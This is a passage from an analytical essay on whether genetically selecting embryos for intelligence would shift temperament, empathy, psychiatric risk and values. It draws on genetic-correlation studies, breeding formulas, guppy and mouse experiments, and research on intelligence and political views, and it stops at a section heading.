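A single figure for intelligence also hides differences between kinds of ability. Psychologists distinguish fluid ability (solving unfamiliar problems) from crystallized ability (using what one has learned, such as vocabulary). In *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders*, Londono-Correa, de la Fuente and colleagues (2025) separated the two by subtraction. They removed whatever the genetics of reaction time could explain from the genetics of fluid ability, then removed whatever reaction time and fluid ability could explain from the genetics of crystallized ability. Finally, they removed what all three could explain from the genetics of schooling, leaving a "non-cognitive" remainder that presumably includes motivation and persistence.

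Genetic risk for schizophrenia and for bipolar disorder correlated with slower reactions and lower fluid ability (−0.16 to −0.28), but with higher crystallized ability and a higher non-cognitive remainder (0.11 to 0.15). Autism correlated positively with crystallized ability and negatively with the non-cognitive remainder. ADHD correlated negatively with fluid ability, crystallized ability and the remainder.

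"Crystallized" here means only the part of knowledge that speed and reasoning don't explain. Ordinary vocabulary tests also draw on speed and reasoning, whose genetic correlations with schizophrenia have the opposite sign. At the midpoints of the reported ranges, these effects nearly cancel, so vocabulary as a whole has a genetic correlation of about −0.02 with schizophrenia. Selecting embryos on a vocabulary score would therefore probably leave the risk of schizophrenia about the same, while selecting on puzzle-solving should lower it a little.

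The distinction also matters for openness, which has a correlation of 0.47 with crystallized intelligence but only 0.02 with general intelligence. One explanation is that curious people seek out books and conversation and so learn more. If so, some of the genetic variants in a polygenic score for vocabulary are variants for curiosity. Children selected with that score might more often question what their parents taught them than children selected for puzzle-solving, even if both groups gained the same number of IQ points.

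These correlations are with genetic risk, and most people with a raised risk never develop the condition. Londoño-Correa stressed this to Dolan (2026), in *Genetic risk for schizophrenia and bipolar disorder is linked to specific types*, and added that the findings do not mean people diagnosed with schizophrenia have better crystallized abilities.

Neither of these studies includes anorexia. Data on it would be useful, because anorexia has a positive genetic correlation with both empathy measures that researchers have studied this way.

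### Empathy

Everyday empathy combines caring about other people's feelings with working out what they are, though a con artist needs only to work them out. Varun Warrier, a geneticist at Cambridge, led two studies, one on each part of empathy, that provide the main genetic evidence.

Warrier and colleagues (2018) measured self-reported empathy with a questionnaire on which people rate themselves on statements about noticing and responding to others' feelings. Among 46,861 customers of the DNA-testing company 23andMe, common genetic variants explained about 11% of the differences in scores. Empathy's genetic correlations were −0.27 with autism, 0.19 with schizophrenia, 0.32 with anorexia and 0.45 with extraversion. None of these traits can substitute for intelligence, for the same reason that neuroticism cannot substitute for agreeableness. The standard errors ranged from 0.04 to 0.09. With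 an error near the top of that range, a study could easily miss a real correlation of 0.1 with intelligence, in either direction.

The companion study used the "Reading the Mind in the Eyes" test, in which participants see photographs of the area around a person's eyes and choose which of four words best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. In a sample of 89,553 people, Warrier and colleagues found that common genetic variants explained only about 6% of the differences in scores. Scores had positive genetic correlations with cognitive ability, schooling, openness and anorexia. So variants that raise intelligence probably also help people read faces, or at least do well on this test. Some of the answer words are fairly difficult, so part of the correlation with cognitive ability may come from vocabulary.

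Neither result shows whether more intelligent people would inherit more concern for others. An enhanced person who was better at reading feelings could use the skill to comfort people or to manipulate them. The samples are also tiny compared with the three million people in the schooling study, and no larger genetic study of either measure seems to have replaced them. For value preservation, the most important number missing from the field is the genetic correlation between intelligence and concern for others.

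### Partners, ancestry and volunteers

Two traits can be genetically correlated even when no variant affects both. If intelligent people tend to marry calm people, their children will inherit variants for intelligence from one parent and for calmness from the other. The two sets of variants will then occur together more often than expected by chance, and LD score regression will tend to count this as a genetic correlation.

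The effect can be substantial. If two traits had no variants in common, but each person's genetic tendency for one trait correlated at 0.1 with their partner's tendency for the other, the traits would have a genetic correlation of about 0.05 after one generation. If people kept choosing partners in the same way, the correlation would approach 0.1, which is nearly as large as some of the figures in the table.

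Partner choice may have inflated the genetic correlation between intelligence and temperament, but how much is uncertain. Schwaba and colleagues used the DNA of spouses, siblings and cousins to estimate how alike partners were in earlier generations. The genetic correlation between partners was between 0.01 and 0.04 for each of the five personality traits, compared with 0.37 for schooling. People evidently do not choose partners with personalities like their own. But this does not rule out a preference for partners who are both clever and calm, which would inflate the correlation between the two traits.

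Differences between populations can have a similar effect. If a variant is more common in a region with good schools and little poverty, it may appear to raise test scores and reduce anxiety without doing either. Researchers adjust for ancestry, but imperfectly. One of the places in the genome that Londono-Correa and colleagues linked to crystallized ability lies near genes associated with tanning and sunburn. They suggest that either their adjustment missed some difference in ancestry, or schools had treated children differently because of how they looked.

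Differences in who volunteers can also bias the results. Schwaba and colleagues found that people with variants for openness and agreeableness were more likely to complete optional questionnaires in UK Biobank, while those with variants for neuroticism answered fewer questions. If intelligent people and agreeable people are both more likely to take part, then the less intelligent participants will tend to be unusually agreeable. This would make the correlation between intelligence and agreeableness more negative in the study than in the population, which could hide a real positive correlation or create a false negative one.

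### Schooling as a stand-in for intelligence

Researchers often use years of schooling as a substitute for intelligence because asking people how long they spent in education is quicker than testing them. This has allowed genetic studies of schooling to reach three million people, about twelve times as many as a widely used study of cognitive performance.

Schooling is an imperfect substitute for intelligence in genetic studies. Many people stay in education because they are persistent, ambitious or well behaved, or because their parents could pay. Londono-Correa and colleagues attribute about 44% of the genetic variation in schooling to what remains after accounting for cognitive ability, and an earlier analysis put it at 57%. De la Fuente and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.44 between schooling and general intelligence, which fell to 0.29 once they allowed for two of the seven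 cognitive tests having their own links to schooling.

Using schooling as a proxy for intelligence can even reverse a result. Several studies found that variants for more schooling went with a higher risk of schizophrenia, although variants for higher intelligence go with a lower one. Conscientiousness, too, correlates negatively with general intelligence but positively (0.21) with the non-cognitive part of schooling. A couple who used a schooling score to choose a brighter child would be selecting partly for diligence and whatever else helps people stay in school. They might be pleased with that, but they would have chosen a different child using a pure intelligence score.

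### What families show

Comparing siblings removes most of these distortions. Suppose again that intelligent people have been marrying calm people, so that variants for intelligence and variants for calmness run in the same families. When Ruth's parents made ten embryos, each embryo got a random half of each parent's DNA. Apart from variants close together on the same chromosome, an embryo that got more of the variants for intelligence was no more likely than its siblings to get the variants for calmness. Choosing the embryo with the highest score would therefore add intelligence without adding calmness. Selection would change a second trait only to the extent that its genetic correlation with intelligence comes from variants that affect both traits or lie close together on a chromosome.

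Family data on personality alone are encouraging. Schwaba and colleagues found that polygenic scores predicted personality differences between fraternal twins just as well as between unrelated people. Scores for schooling keep only about 60% of their strength within families, compared with the roughly 80% that Lee and Morris cite for intelligence. In Icelandic families, 96% of the predictive power of the personality scores came from variants that parents had passed on, compared with 75% for schooling. The rest came from variants that the parents carried but did not pass on. These can predict a child's traits because they affect the home the parents provide, because partners resemble each other, or because the adjustment for ancestry was incomplete.

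The evidence is less consistent for the traits closest to values. In the team's within-family genome-wide study of up to 50,725 people, the results for neuroticism (genetic correlation 0.75) and agreeableness (0.79) matched the population results less closely than those for the other traits did.

All of this concerns one trait at a time. Predicting how choosing Ruth affected her temperament requires the genetic correlation between intelligence and temperament *within* families, which nobody has estimated precisely. Slaney and colleagues tried a sibling version of their analysis for intelligence, depressive symptoms and wellbeing, but the margins of error were too wide for the results to be useful. Any estimate of how far a large gain in intelligence would shift temperament therefore has to start from the population figures. Those for distress and mental illness are probably somewhat too large,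 and there is no reliable figure for compassion.

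## How far would a large genetic gain in intelligence shift temperament and empathy?

Plant and animal breeders often find that selecting for one trait moves another, and they have a formula for predicting how far. It works the same way for human embryos. If X is the trait under selection and Y is some other trait, then

shift in Y = genetic correlation × √(heritability of Y ÷ heritability of X) × gain in X

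with the shift and the gain both in standard deviations.

A gain of 50 IQ points, or 3.33 SDs, is a useful test case. No clinic can produce one, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, an advocate of genetic enhancement who writes as tsvibt, has worked out what it would take. Existing polygenic scores explain a little over a ninth of the variance in IQ, so they correlate with IQ at about one third. A genome ten SDs above average on such a score should therefore raise IQ by about 3.33 SDs. The best of ten embryos is only about one SD above its siblings' average on the score, so reaching ten would take many rounds of selection in the laboratory or extensive editing.

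### Worked examples

Start with the genetic correlation of −0.19 that Slaney and colleagues found between intelligence and negative affect. Suppose that the heritability is 0.4 for negative affect and 0.6 for IQ. Then

shift in negative affect = −0.19 × √(0.4 ÷ 0.6) × 3.33 ≈ −0.52

The square root is needed because genes account for only part of the spread in each trait. One SD of genetic differences in IQ equals √0.6, or 0.77, ordinary SDs, so a gain of 3.33 ordinary SDs is 4.3 genetic SDs. Multiplying by −0.19 gives a fall of 0.82 genetic SDs in negative affect. Each of those equals √0.4, or 0.63, ordinary SDs, so the fall is 0.52 ordinary SDs. The typical enhanced person would feel less distress than about 70% of people do today, but about 30% of enhanced people would still feel more than today's average.

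A modest shift in the average can greatly change how many people have an uncommon condition. Geneticists often treat a condition like autism as the top end of a bell-shaped distribution of liability, to which many small influences contribute. If 1% of people have the condition, the threshold is 2.33 SDs above the average liability. With a genetic correlation of +0.2 and a heritability of 0.8, a gain of 50 IQ points would raise the average liability by 0.77 SDs. That would leave the threshold 1.56 SDs away, and about 6% of enhanced people would cross it. The +0.2 is only an illustration. With the 0.08 that de la Fuente and colleagues estimated for autism, the share would be about 2%.

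The table applies the formula to three IQ gains: the roughly 5 points that clinics can offer now, 50 points, and the 105 points (seven SDs) that some advocates want. The assumed heritability is 0.6 for IQ, 0.8 for the two psychiatric conditions and 0.4 for everything else, and the correlation for compassion is a guess.

| Trait | Genetic correlation with intelligence | Shift at +5 points | Shift at +50 points | Shift at +105 points |
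|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative affect | −0.19 | −0.05 SD | −0.52 SD | −1.09 SD |
| Conscientiousness | −0.12 | −0.03 SD | −0.33 SD | −0.69 SD |
| Autism liability | 0.08 | 0.03 SD | 0.31 SD | 0.65 SD |
| Schizophrenia liability | −0.39 | −0.15 SD | −1.50 SD | −3.15 SD |
| Compassion (guess) | −0.10 | −0.03 SD | −0.27 SD | −0.57 SD |

With a 5-point gain, parents wouldn't notice any of these shifts in their own child. With a 50-point gain, some shifts are substantial, and the predicted drop in schizophrenia is suspiciously large, from about one person in 100 to fewer than one in 10,000. Either a gain of that size would nearly abolish schizophrenia, or the formula stops being accurate somewhere before 50 points.

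If compassion has a genetic correlation of −0.1 with intelligence, which existing studies could have missed, a 50-point gain would raise the share of people more than two standard deviations below today's average compassion from about 2% to 4%. For average compassion to fall by a full standard deviation, which would raise that share to 16%, the correlation would have to be about −0.37. No known correlation between general intelligence and a personality trait comes close to that. The true correlation for compassion could equally well be positive, in which case enhanced people would be kinder than the rest of us.

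Some advocates use a rougher rule and multiply the gain in IQ by the ordinary correlation between IQ and the other trait. For personality, those correlations are mostly below 0.3 and often below 0.2. At 0.25, someone four SDs above average in IQ would on average be one SD from the mean on the other trait. Intelligence that high occurs in one person in 20,000, but a temperament that far from the mean in one direction occurs in one in six, so friends might notice it but would probably not find it strange. The breeder's formula gives 0.82 SDs for the same case, which is close to the rough rule's answer. A shift of this size is less reassuring for a population than for one person, because it would make extreme cases much more common.

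### Holding other traits fixed

To raise intelligence without shifting a correlated trait, a clinic could subtract from each embryo's IQ score the part that also predicts that trait, then rank the embryos by what remains. If the scores for both traits were perfect, selection would leave the second trait unchanged, and the IQ gain would be multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the genetic correlation. At r = 0.2 the factor is 0.98, so a gain of 50 points becomes 49. For schizophrenia, where r is −0.39, it becomes 46. Holding five traits constant at once, each correlated at 0.2 with intelligence and unrelated to the others, would leave a gain of about 45 points.

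This trade-off is very favorable, but only for traits that geneticists can predict. Common variants explain 4.8% of the differences in agreeableness between people. If the trait's heritability is 40%, a perfect score built from those variants would capture 12% of the genetic differences. Holding that score fixed would therefore remove only about 12% of any shift in agreeableness, assuming that the variants it misses are related to intelligence in the same way as those it includes. Real scores capture less, because researchers have only noisy estimates of each variant's effect. Kindness is harder to measure than agreeableness, and wisdom is harder still, since psychologists would first have to agree on a test for it that a million people could take.

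Selecting on a poor measure can also do harm. Suppose a company built a kindness score from self-rating questionnaires. Some of the genetic variants in the score would make people kinder, and others would make them think well of themselves. In ordinary use the mixture might not matter much, but parents who selected hard on the score could end up with children whose main difference was confidence in their own kindness. tsvibt (2022) calls this Goodharting in *Downside risks of genomic selection*, after the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The same applies to IQ. Two people with the same high test score may think in quite different ways, and selecting on the score could produce a generation who were all clever in the same way.

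Parents' deliberate choices could also do harm. Many would probably select against the risk of autism, bipolar disorder or schizophrenia more readily than for kindness. Some valuable kinds of oddness may depend on combinations of variants that each look slightly bad alone. A genetic study that examines variants one at a time would miss the value of the combination, and selection would gradually break the combination up.

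### Beyond the range of the data

The breeder's formula assumes that effects keep adding up in a straight line. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who is sceptical of plans to rely on enhanced people, doubts that anyone could check this assumption for gains as large as those proposed. Such gains would take people to the far end of a bell curve or past it, and a study of any size will include few people from that range. He thinks we could predict what such people would be like no better than AI developers can predict what the next tenfold increase in scale will bring.

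He is clearly right about seven SDs, but there are some data at 50 points. About one person in 2,300 is that far above average, so the largest of the UK Biobank test samples, with 331,679 people, should include about 140 of them. Giving those 140 people a personality questionnaire would estimate their average to within about 0.17 SDs, which is precise enough to detect the predicted half-SD fall in distress but not a small change in compassion.

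Advocates suggest a better approach, studying people who already have very high polygenic scores. An embryo that parents select has a natural genome, so it should turn out like a living person who got the same score by chance. This works for small gains. Someone in the top thousandth on today's scores is about 3.1 SDs above average, which corresponds to 15 extra IQ points, and researchers could find hundreds of such people in existing databases. But the highest scorer among eight billion people would be only about 6.3 SDs above average, which corresponds to about 32 points. A 50-point gain from today's scores would require a score about ten SDs above average, which nobody alive has, so this approach can't show what such a gain would do.

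Because current scores capture only a small part of the genetic variation in IQ, selection would have to push that part to an extreme to gain 50 points. If a future score captured every genetic influence on IQ, the same gain would require only 4.3 SDs, and nearly 70,000 people alive today should have genomes that good. Better scores would therefore make a given gain safer. Parents who waited for them would be copying something that already occurs naturally, at least in its total genetic effect on IQ.

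A large gain does not depend on any particular set of variants. If IQ were the number of heads in 10,000 coin tosses, with each coin representing a variant, one SD would be 50 heads. If geneticists could identify 1,000 of the coins, about 500 of those would already show heads. Turning over 167 of the other 500 would add about 3.3 SDs, and there are far more ways to choose those 167 than there are atoms in the observable universe. A clinic could therefore easily avoid variants with known bad effects. It could not select against a side effect that nobody has measured, and one random set would produce the same shift on average as any other. If clinics used different sets, though, a bad combination would harm a few children instead of all of them.

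The effects of heavy editing are harder to predict than those of selection within one family. Each edit might be harmless alone, and the usual genetic studies assume that it stays harmless when combined with others. tsvibt gives the example of Robert Wadlow, who grew to almost nine feet, had circulation problems and died at 22. Wadlow's height came from a hormonal abnormality, not from thousands of ordinary variants, but it suggests what could happen if someone combined enough of them. The circulatory system copes with the few centimetres that 50 height variants add, but it might fail with 1,000, and no study of people of normal height would have predicted that. A large gain in intelligence might similarly cause problems with the brain's blood supply, energy demand or physical space for connections. It might also upset the balance between competing parts of the brain, which could change a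 person's character before it caused a recognisable illness.

Repeated selection in the laboratory falls in between. Technicians would breed several generations of cells and keep the best each time, without anyone being born. The final genome would consist of natural pieces in an arrangement that had never produced a living adult. Unless the technicians took care, it would also contain many stretches where both copies of the DNA were identical (homozygosity), which exposes harmful variants that a different second copy would normally mask.

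Homozygosity may affect personality as well as health. Fieder and Huber (2026), in *Increasing homozygosity is associated with a less open personality*, compared about 7,800 people from a long-running study in Wisconsin. For each additional SD of homozygosity, openness was 0.03 to 0.04 SDs lower on most of their measures, and agreeableness was about 0.03 SDs lower. These effects are tiny, and they may not be genetic, since parents who are distantly related to each other may also live in closer-knit communities, which could make their children less open. But ordinary polygenic scores would miss this kind of effect, and careless repeated selection could raise homozygosity by much more than one SD. A laboratory could detect that increase by sequencing the embryo.

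### Guppies with larger brains

Nobody can breed people for intelligence to see what else changes, but biologists have bred guppies for larger brains. *A larger brain confers a benefit* describes how they started with three groups of 75 pairs and let each pair breed before killing the parents and weighing their brains. In each group, the offspring of the 15 pairs with the largest brains for their body length founded one line, and the offspring of the 15 with the smallest founded another. The biologists repeated this selection in later generations. Males from the large-brained lines were better at learning their way to a mate.

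In *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation*, Kotrschal, Lievens and colleagues (2014) tested the temperament of these fish, whose lines by then differed by 9% in relative brain size. They filmed 72 guppies, one at a time, for 15 minutes each in a bare round arena. Frightened guppies swim fast and keep to the wall. The large-brained fish calmed down and began to explore sooner than the small-brained fish. Large-brained females also ventured into the open centre more than small-brained females did, but brain size made no difference to this among males.

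Other fish from the same lines spent half an hour in a small, brightly lit beaker. The large-brained ones produced less of the stress hormone cortisol, although the two groups had the same levels when undisturbed. The team also dropped an unfamiliar food pellet into the tanks of 48 fish each day for a week. The large-brained fish did worse on this test, with about 60% lower odds of eating the pellet. Kotrschal and colleagues think this was because they were more attached to their routine of feeding near the surface.

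Selection for a better brain therefore seems to have produced calmer fish with more rigid habits. The lower stress matches the negative correlation between intelligence and distress in humans. But the evidence is weaker than the reported statistics suggest, because the nearly 3,000 arena measurements came from 72 fish in only six lines, and small breeding lines can drift apart by chance. It is also unclear whether the genes for brain size affect fear directly. Kotrschal and colleagues suggest that a fish with a better brain works out sooner that it is safe, in which case intelligence would cause the calm.

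The effect may also depend on which part of the brain grows. *Relative telencephalon size does not affect collective motion in the guppy* reports that earlier tests had found no change in boldness in guppies bred for a larger telencephalon, the front part of the brain. The benefits of a larger brain are also uneven. By the fifth generation, the original lines differed by 15.4% in relative brain size and 11.9% in number of neurons, but *Brain size does not predict learning strategies* reports that this did not change the fish's learning strategy when the rewarded choice kept switching.

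### Mice with better memories

Experiments on mice are closer to editing, since they usually change one gene by a large amount. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* (Lee, 2014) lists 47 kinds of mutant mouse with improved memory, a surprising number given that most mutations of genes active in the brain make memory worse. The best known carry extra copies of the gene for NR2B, part of a receptor that helps a neuron detect two signals arriving together. Mice normally make less NR2B as adults, but these mutants keep making a lot, so their receptors let in more calcium and connections between neurons strengthen more easily.

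These mice learned the position of a platform hidden under water more quickly. They also formed stronger memories of places and sounds that the experimenters had paired with electric shocks, and lost their fear faster once the shocks stopped. Their level of fear therefore depends more on recent experience than an ordinary mouse's does.

The extra NR2B also changed how the mice responded to pain. *NMDA Receptor Dependent Long-term Potentiation in Chronic Pain* reports that they responded normally to brief pain but more strongly than other mice after inflammation. *Investigation of Molecular Mechanism of Chronic Pain in the Anterior Cingulate Cortex* describes experiments in which they reacted more in the last phase after a formalin injection and were more sensitive to touch one and three days after an injection of another irritant. The extra NR2B made neurons respond more strongly in the anterior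 cingulate cortex, one of the areas that process pain. The change that improved the mice's memory also seems to have helped their brains retain the effects of an injury.

Other mutants show different side effects. Mice with an overactive form of CREB, a protein that switches on genes needed for long-term memory, licked the sore paw for less time after formalin, spending 288 seconds on it in the middle phase of the test compared with 454 for normal mice. Each group had only six or seven mice. The paper's title, *Genetic enhancement of neuropathic and inflammatory pain by forebrain upregulation*, refers to increased pain, so the direction of the effect seems to depend on the kind of pain. Two of the mutants in Lee's list were better than normal mice at finding the platform but worse at remembering where they had received a shock.

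Anyone who makes a few powerful edits to a human embryo should expect similar surprises. They are less of a worry when selecting on thousands of common variants, because the variants' opposing side effects largely cancel out. None of these experiments measured anything much like compassion. The CREB mice were better at recognising a mouse they had met before, which doesn't show that they cared about it.

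### Why are people not already more intelligent?

Evolution also gives a general reason to suspect hidden drawbacks. In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) propose asking why people have not already evolved a given enhancement if it would be so beneficial. They call this the evolutionary optimality challenge. If nobody can think of a good answer, the enhancement probably has a drawback that nobody has noticed. Advocates of genetic enhancement call a similar idea Algernon's law, after the mouse in Daniel Keyes's story whose extra intelligence does not last.

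Bostrom and Sandberg describe three kinds of good explanation for why evolution has not already produced a proposed enhancement. Circumstances may have changed since our ancestors' time, evolution may have been unable to make the improvement, or we may want something that evolution did not favour. All three could apply to intelligence, and they have different implications for values.

The most reassuring explanation for why evolution has not already made humans more intelligent is that circumstances have changed. The brain makes up 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. A brain that needed more energy could have been fatal in a bad winter, and a larger head could have killed mother and child at birth. Now most people in rich countries have plenty of food and access to caesarean sections. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary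 Optimality Challenge*, add that abstract thought is far more useful in modern life than it was in hunting and gathering. They suggest that greater mathematical ability might be worth having even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for navigating by landmarks. An enhanced person could accept these trade-offs without becoming less kind.

Evolution is also slow. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that improves the chances of leaving descendants by 0.1% takes about 230,000 years to spread from one person in 10,000 to half the population. Meanwhile, new, slightly harmful mutations keep appearing. tsvibt argues that parents could select against these much more strongly than natural selection has. If a large share of the differences in intelligence comes from such mutations, removing them should do little hidden harm and might improve other things that depend on a healthy brain.

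The remaining explanation, that evolution favoured something other than what we want, is more troubling. Bostrom and Sandberg illustrate it with a hypothetical drug that makes people more compassionate. Our ancestors could presumably have evolved more compassion, but someone who spared defeated enemies, or who could not credibly threaten revenge, would have left fewer descendants. These effects would be good for society now, so the drug passes the test. They also mention a theory that sociopathy persists because it is advantageous as long as it is rare. On this view, the present amount of human kindness is not optimal, and raising it would not necessarily cause harm.

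Natural selection would not necessarily have kept intelligence and kindness together, because a variant can spread for one effect despite another. For example, the ε4 version of the gene for apolipoprotein E raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but makes childhood diarrhoea less common. If some variants for intelligence have remained uncommon because they use more energy, parents can choose them without worry. But perhaps others have remained uncommon because they made people less devoted to their children or less loyal to their friends. In that case, selecting for intelligence would make these unwanted traits more common. For most of the variants in today's polygenic scores, nobody knows whether either explanation is true.

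## Does being more intelligent change what people value?

Genetic enhancement could affect values through higher intelligence itself, as well as through shared genes. An enhanced person might see flaws in a doctrine that their parents never questioned, or might be clever enough to get away with things that others can't. No clinic could avoid changes like these by choosing different variants. They could also affect an upload if somebody found a way to make it more intelligent.

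### Personality and mental health

The largest survey of the subject, *Meta-analytic relations between personality and cognitive ability* (Stanek and Ones, 2023), pools 60,690 correlations from data on millions of people. In the accompanying book, *Of Anchors & Sails*, Stanek and Ones report that agreeableness as a whole has almost no relation to ability, perhaps because its two main components correlate with it in opposite directions. Compassion has a correlation of 0.26 with general ability, while politeness has small negative correlations.

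This compassion figure is the closest available substitute for the missing genetic correlation between intelligence and concern for others. If intelligence itself produced compassion at that rate, a 50-point IQ gain would raise average compassion by about 0.87 SDs. But the 357,568 people behind the figure came from only 17 samples, so one giant sample probably supplied most of them. Stanek and Ones (2023) note in *Personality-Intelligence Relations Excluding Project Talent* that some of their results weakened when they left out their largest data set. The correlation between compassion and inductive reasoning is only 0.13. People may also overstate their compassion when they rate themselves.

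More intelligent people also tend to be slightly calmer and less suspicious. *Personality-Intelligence Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) reports that general ability correlates at −0.08 with neuroticism and −0.17 with suspiciousness. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites a finding that gifted students scored 0.26 standard deviations lower on neuroticism than other students. *Cognitive Ability, Personality, and Psychopathology* (Colom and Shih Ma, 2024) reviews earlier studies that found correlations of −0.11 to −0.17 between ability and a general tendency to mental illness. These findings don't support the idea that very intelligent people are usually troubled.

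In Colom and Shih Ma's own data, from 299 psychology students in Madrid, however, ability had no significant relation to psychiatric symptoms, and abler students were less agreeable (−0.24). The link with agreeableness disappeared when the researchers analysed ability and personality separately. University admission could also produce such a link if applicants with weaker test scores got in partly by being cooperative at school.

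Openness to experience shows why these correlations are a poor guide to what enhancement would do. *Is There a "Gifted Personality"?* cites meta-analyses that found a correlation of 0.25 to 0.33 between openness and intelligence, but the genetic correlation between openness and general intelligence was only 0.02. If both figures are right, intelligent people are more open mainly because of their circumstances, such as access to books and universities, and an enhanced child without those advantages might be no more open than anyone else. However, the genetic figure could be too low, because it is based on only two questions about openness.

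### Morality, religion, trust and crime

Zakharin and Bates asked two groups of British adults how much they cared about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. They also tested the reasoning of 463 people in one group and 857 in the other. *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (Dolan, 2025) reports that people who scored higher on reasoning gave less weight to all six concerns, though the associations were modest.

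Oddly, more intelligent people describe themselves as more compassionate but rate care as less important. They may be kind without treating kindness as a moral rule. Another possibility is that people who find a questionnaire difficult may tend to agree with any statement in it, which would raise their scores on all six concerns even if their morals were the same as everyone else's.

Other research finds a split between the six moral concerns. Reynolds et al. (2020), in *Bound Together for God and Country*, report that people who think less analytically care more about loyalty, authority and purity, but not more about harm and fairness. PsyPost's *Abstract thinking increases focus on harm and fairness* describes a 2013 experiment in which thinking abstractly made both liberals and conservatives put more weight on harm and fairness and less on the other concerns. An experiment is better evidence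 of cause than a survey, but this one changed how people were thinking at the time, not their intelligence. According to PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds*, people with lower fluid intelligence valued tradition and security more, though every link in that study was weak. Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019), in *Bright mind, moral mind?*, found no relation between intelligence and willingness to sacrifice one person to save several.

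In these studies, more intelligent people fairly consistently care less about tradition, authority and purity. The evidence on whether they care more or less about other people's welfare is mixed.

Religion follows a similar pattern. PsyPost (2018) reports that among 8,883 people in 33 countries, those who did worse at finding the missing number in a sequence were more likely to be religious. However, research described in *Analytic thinking undermines religious belief, intelligence undermines social conservatism, study suggests* (Dolan, 2017) linked religion more closely to relying on intuition than to lower ability.

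Intelligent people also tend to trust others more, which makes cooperation easier. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (Dawson, 2026), a study of 24,140 people in Britain, found that this link was only about half as strong among people who had disadvantaged childhoods, according to the University of Bath's *Childhood disadvantage can limit the social benefits of intelligence later in life*. An intelligent person who grew up among unreliable people may have correctly learned not to trust them.

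*The clashing nature of rebelliousness*, a study of 3,330 seventeen-year-olds, notes that delinquent behaviour is associated with lower intelligence. This is weak evidence about values, because a more intelligent teenager may have the same impulses as other teenagers but more to lose by acting on them.

### Siblings with different polygenic scores

All these links could come from family background. Educated liberal parents, for example, might give a child both a large vocabulary and liberal opinions. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues tried to rule this out in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment* (2024). They began from a meta-analysis that found a correlation of −0.20 between intelligence and right-wing attitudes, and of −0.30 between intelligence and authoritarianism.

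Edwards and colleagues studied more than 300 families in Minnesota, some with biological children and some with adopted children, many of whom were born in South Korea. The children took IQ tests at about 15 and answered questions about politics at about 32, such as whether obedience and respect for authority are the most important virtues for children to learn. The researchers combined the answers on authoritarianism, equality, social issues and economics into a single scale from right to left.

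Across the whole sample, which included the parents, each additional SD of IQ was associated with political views 0.35 SDs further left. When the team compared siblings, which removes the effects of anything they share, the figure fell to 0.26. But siblings have different friends, teachers and illnesses, and some of these might affect both IQ and politics.

None of those experiences can change a person's DNA, so Edwards and colleagues used polygenic scores for cognitive performance. Holding the parents' average score constant leaves only the random part of a child's inheritance. They assumed that agencies had placed the adopted children with families more or less at random, so the children's scores were unrelated to the homes they grew up in.

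Each additional SD on the polygenic score went with views about 0.15 SDs further left. To turn this into an effect of IQ, the team used Mendelian randomisation, which in its simplest form is a division:

effect of IQ on politics = effect of score on politics ÷ effect of score on IQ ≈ 0.15 ÷ 0.28 ≈ 0.54

(The 0.28 follows from the other two figures.) The effect on authoritarianism was larger still, at −0.67, and people with higher scores were also more liberal on social issues. With the parents' scores held constant, there was no clear effect on economic views or religiousness. The study therefore gives little reason to think that Ruth's high score led her to leave her parents' religion, though a study this small could easily have missed such an effect.

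The study is also too small for the 0.54 to be reliable, and the margin of error runs from about 0.17 to 0.91. Edwards and colleagues calculate that if the true effect were 0.30, their genetic method would have had only a 40% chance of detecting it, and studies with so little statistical power tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. The plain sibling figure of 0.26 is a safer estimate. A study of about 700 Swedish siblings also found that the link between IQ and political views was about as strong within families as between them.

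The design also can't show that the score affects politics *through* intelligence. Some of the variants in the score might make people more open to new experiences, and so more liberal, without improving their reasoning. Choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos raises the score by about one SD, so the child would probably end up about 0.15 SDs further left, whatever the mechanism. But the mechanism matters for deciding whether the child has lost something, since someone whose views differ because of temperament has not necessarily been persuaded by a better argument.

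At the sibling rate of 0.26, a gain of 50 IQ points would move people 0.87 SDs to the left, so the typical enhanced person would be further left than about 81% of people today. That would be a bigger change than the predicted half-SD fall in distress. But the direction might be different elsewhere. Edwards and colleagues note that over 90% of the variation in earlier estimates came from differences between the studies rather than from chance. Earlier research had linked intelligence with slightly more right-wing economic views, whereas in Minnesota the more intelligent people were further left on economics too. Edwards and colleagues speculate that more intelligent people moved left over social issues and then adopted their new allies' economic views. They cite an older example of party loyalty, in which support for price controls among Republican activists rose from 37% to 82% after President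 Nixon introduced them.

### Does intelligence change politics without college?

When Edwards and colleagues held education and income constant, the sibling estimate fell only slightly, from 0.26 to 0.23, which they take as a sign that intelligence affects political views directly. The genetic estimate fell from 0.54 to 0.38 and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

Isen, Ludeke and colleagues (2024) propose in *Is Progressive Ideology on the Test?* that education plays a larger part. They followed 2,769 young people, also from Minnesota, and asked them at ages 17, 24 and 29 about their attitudes to matters such as religious authority and strict parenting. Petrova (2026) reports in *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* that intelligence had no relation to these attitudes at 17. In their twenties, those who never went to college became slightly more traditional,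 however intelligent they were, while those who went became less traditional, with the most intelligent changing most.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Holding education constant removes an effect that college has on everybody equally, but not one that it has mainly on clever students. The link may also have existed at 17 but been hidden. *The clashing nature of rebelliousness* points out that teenagers with nontraditional attitudes are often delinquent as well, and delinquency is correlated with lower intelligence, so the two tendencies could cancel out.

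Isen and colleagues consider two explanations for the college effect. Brighter students may think more deeply about what they learn, or they may be quicker to notice which opinions carry prestige. If prestige is the main reason, a very intelligent child at a strict seminary might absorb its orthodoxy more fully than its other students.

### More capable without being wiser

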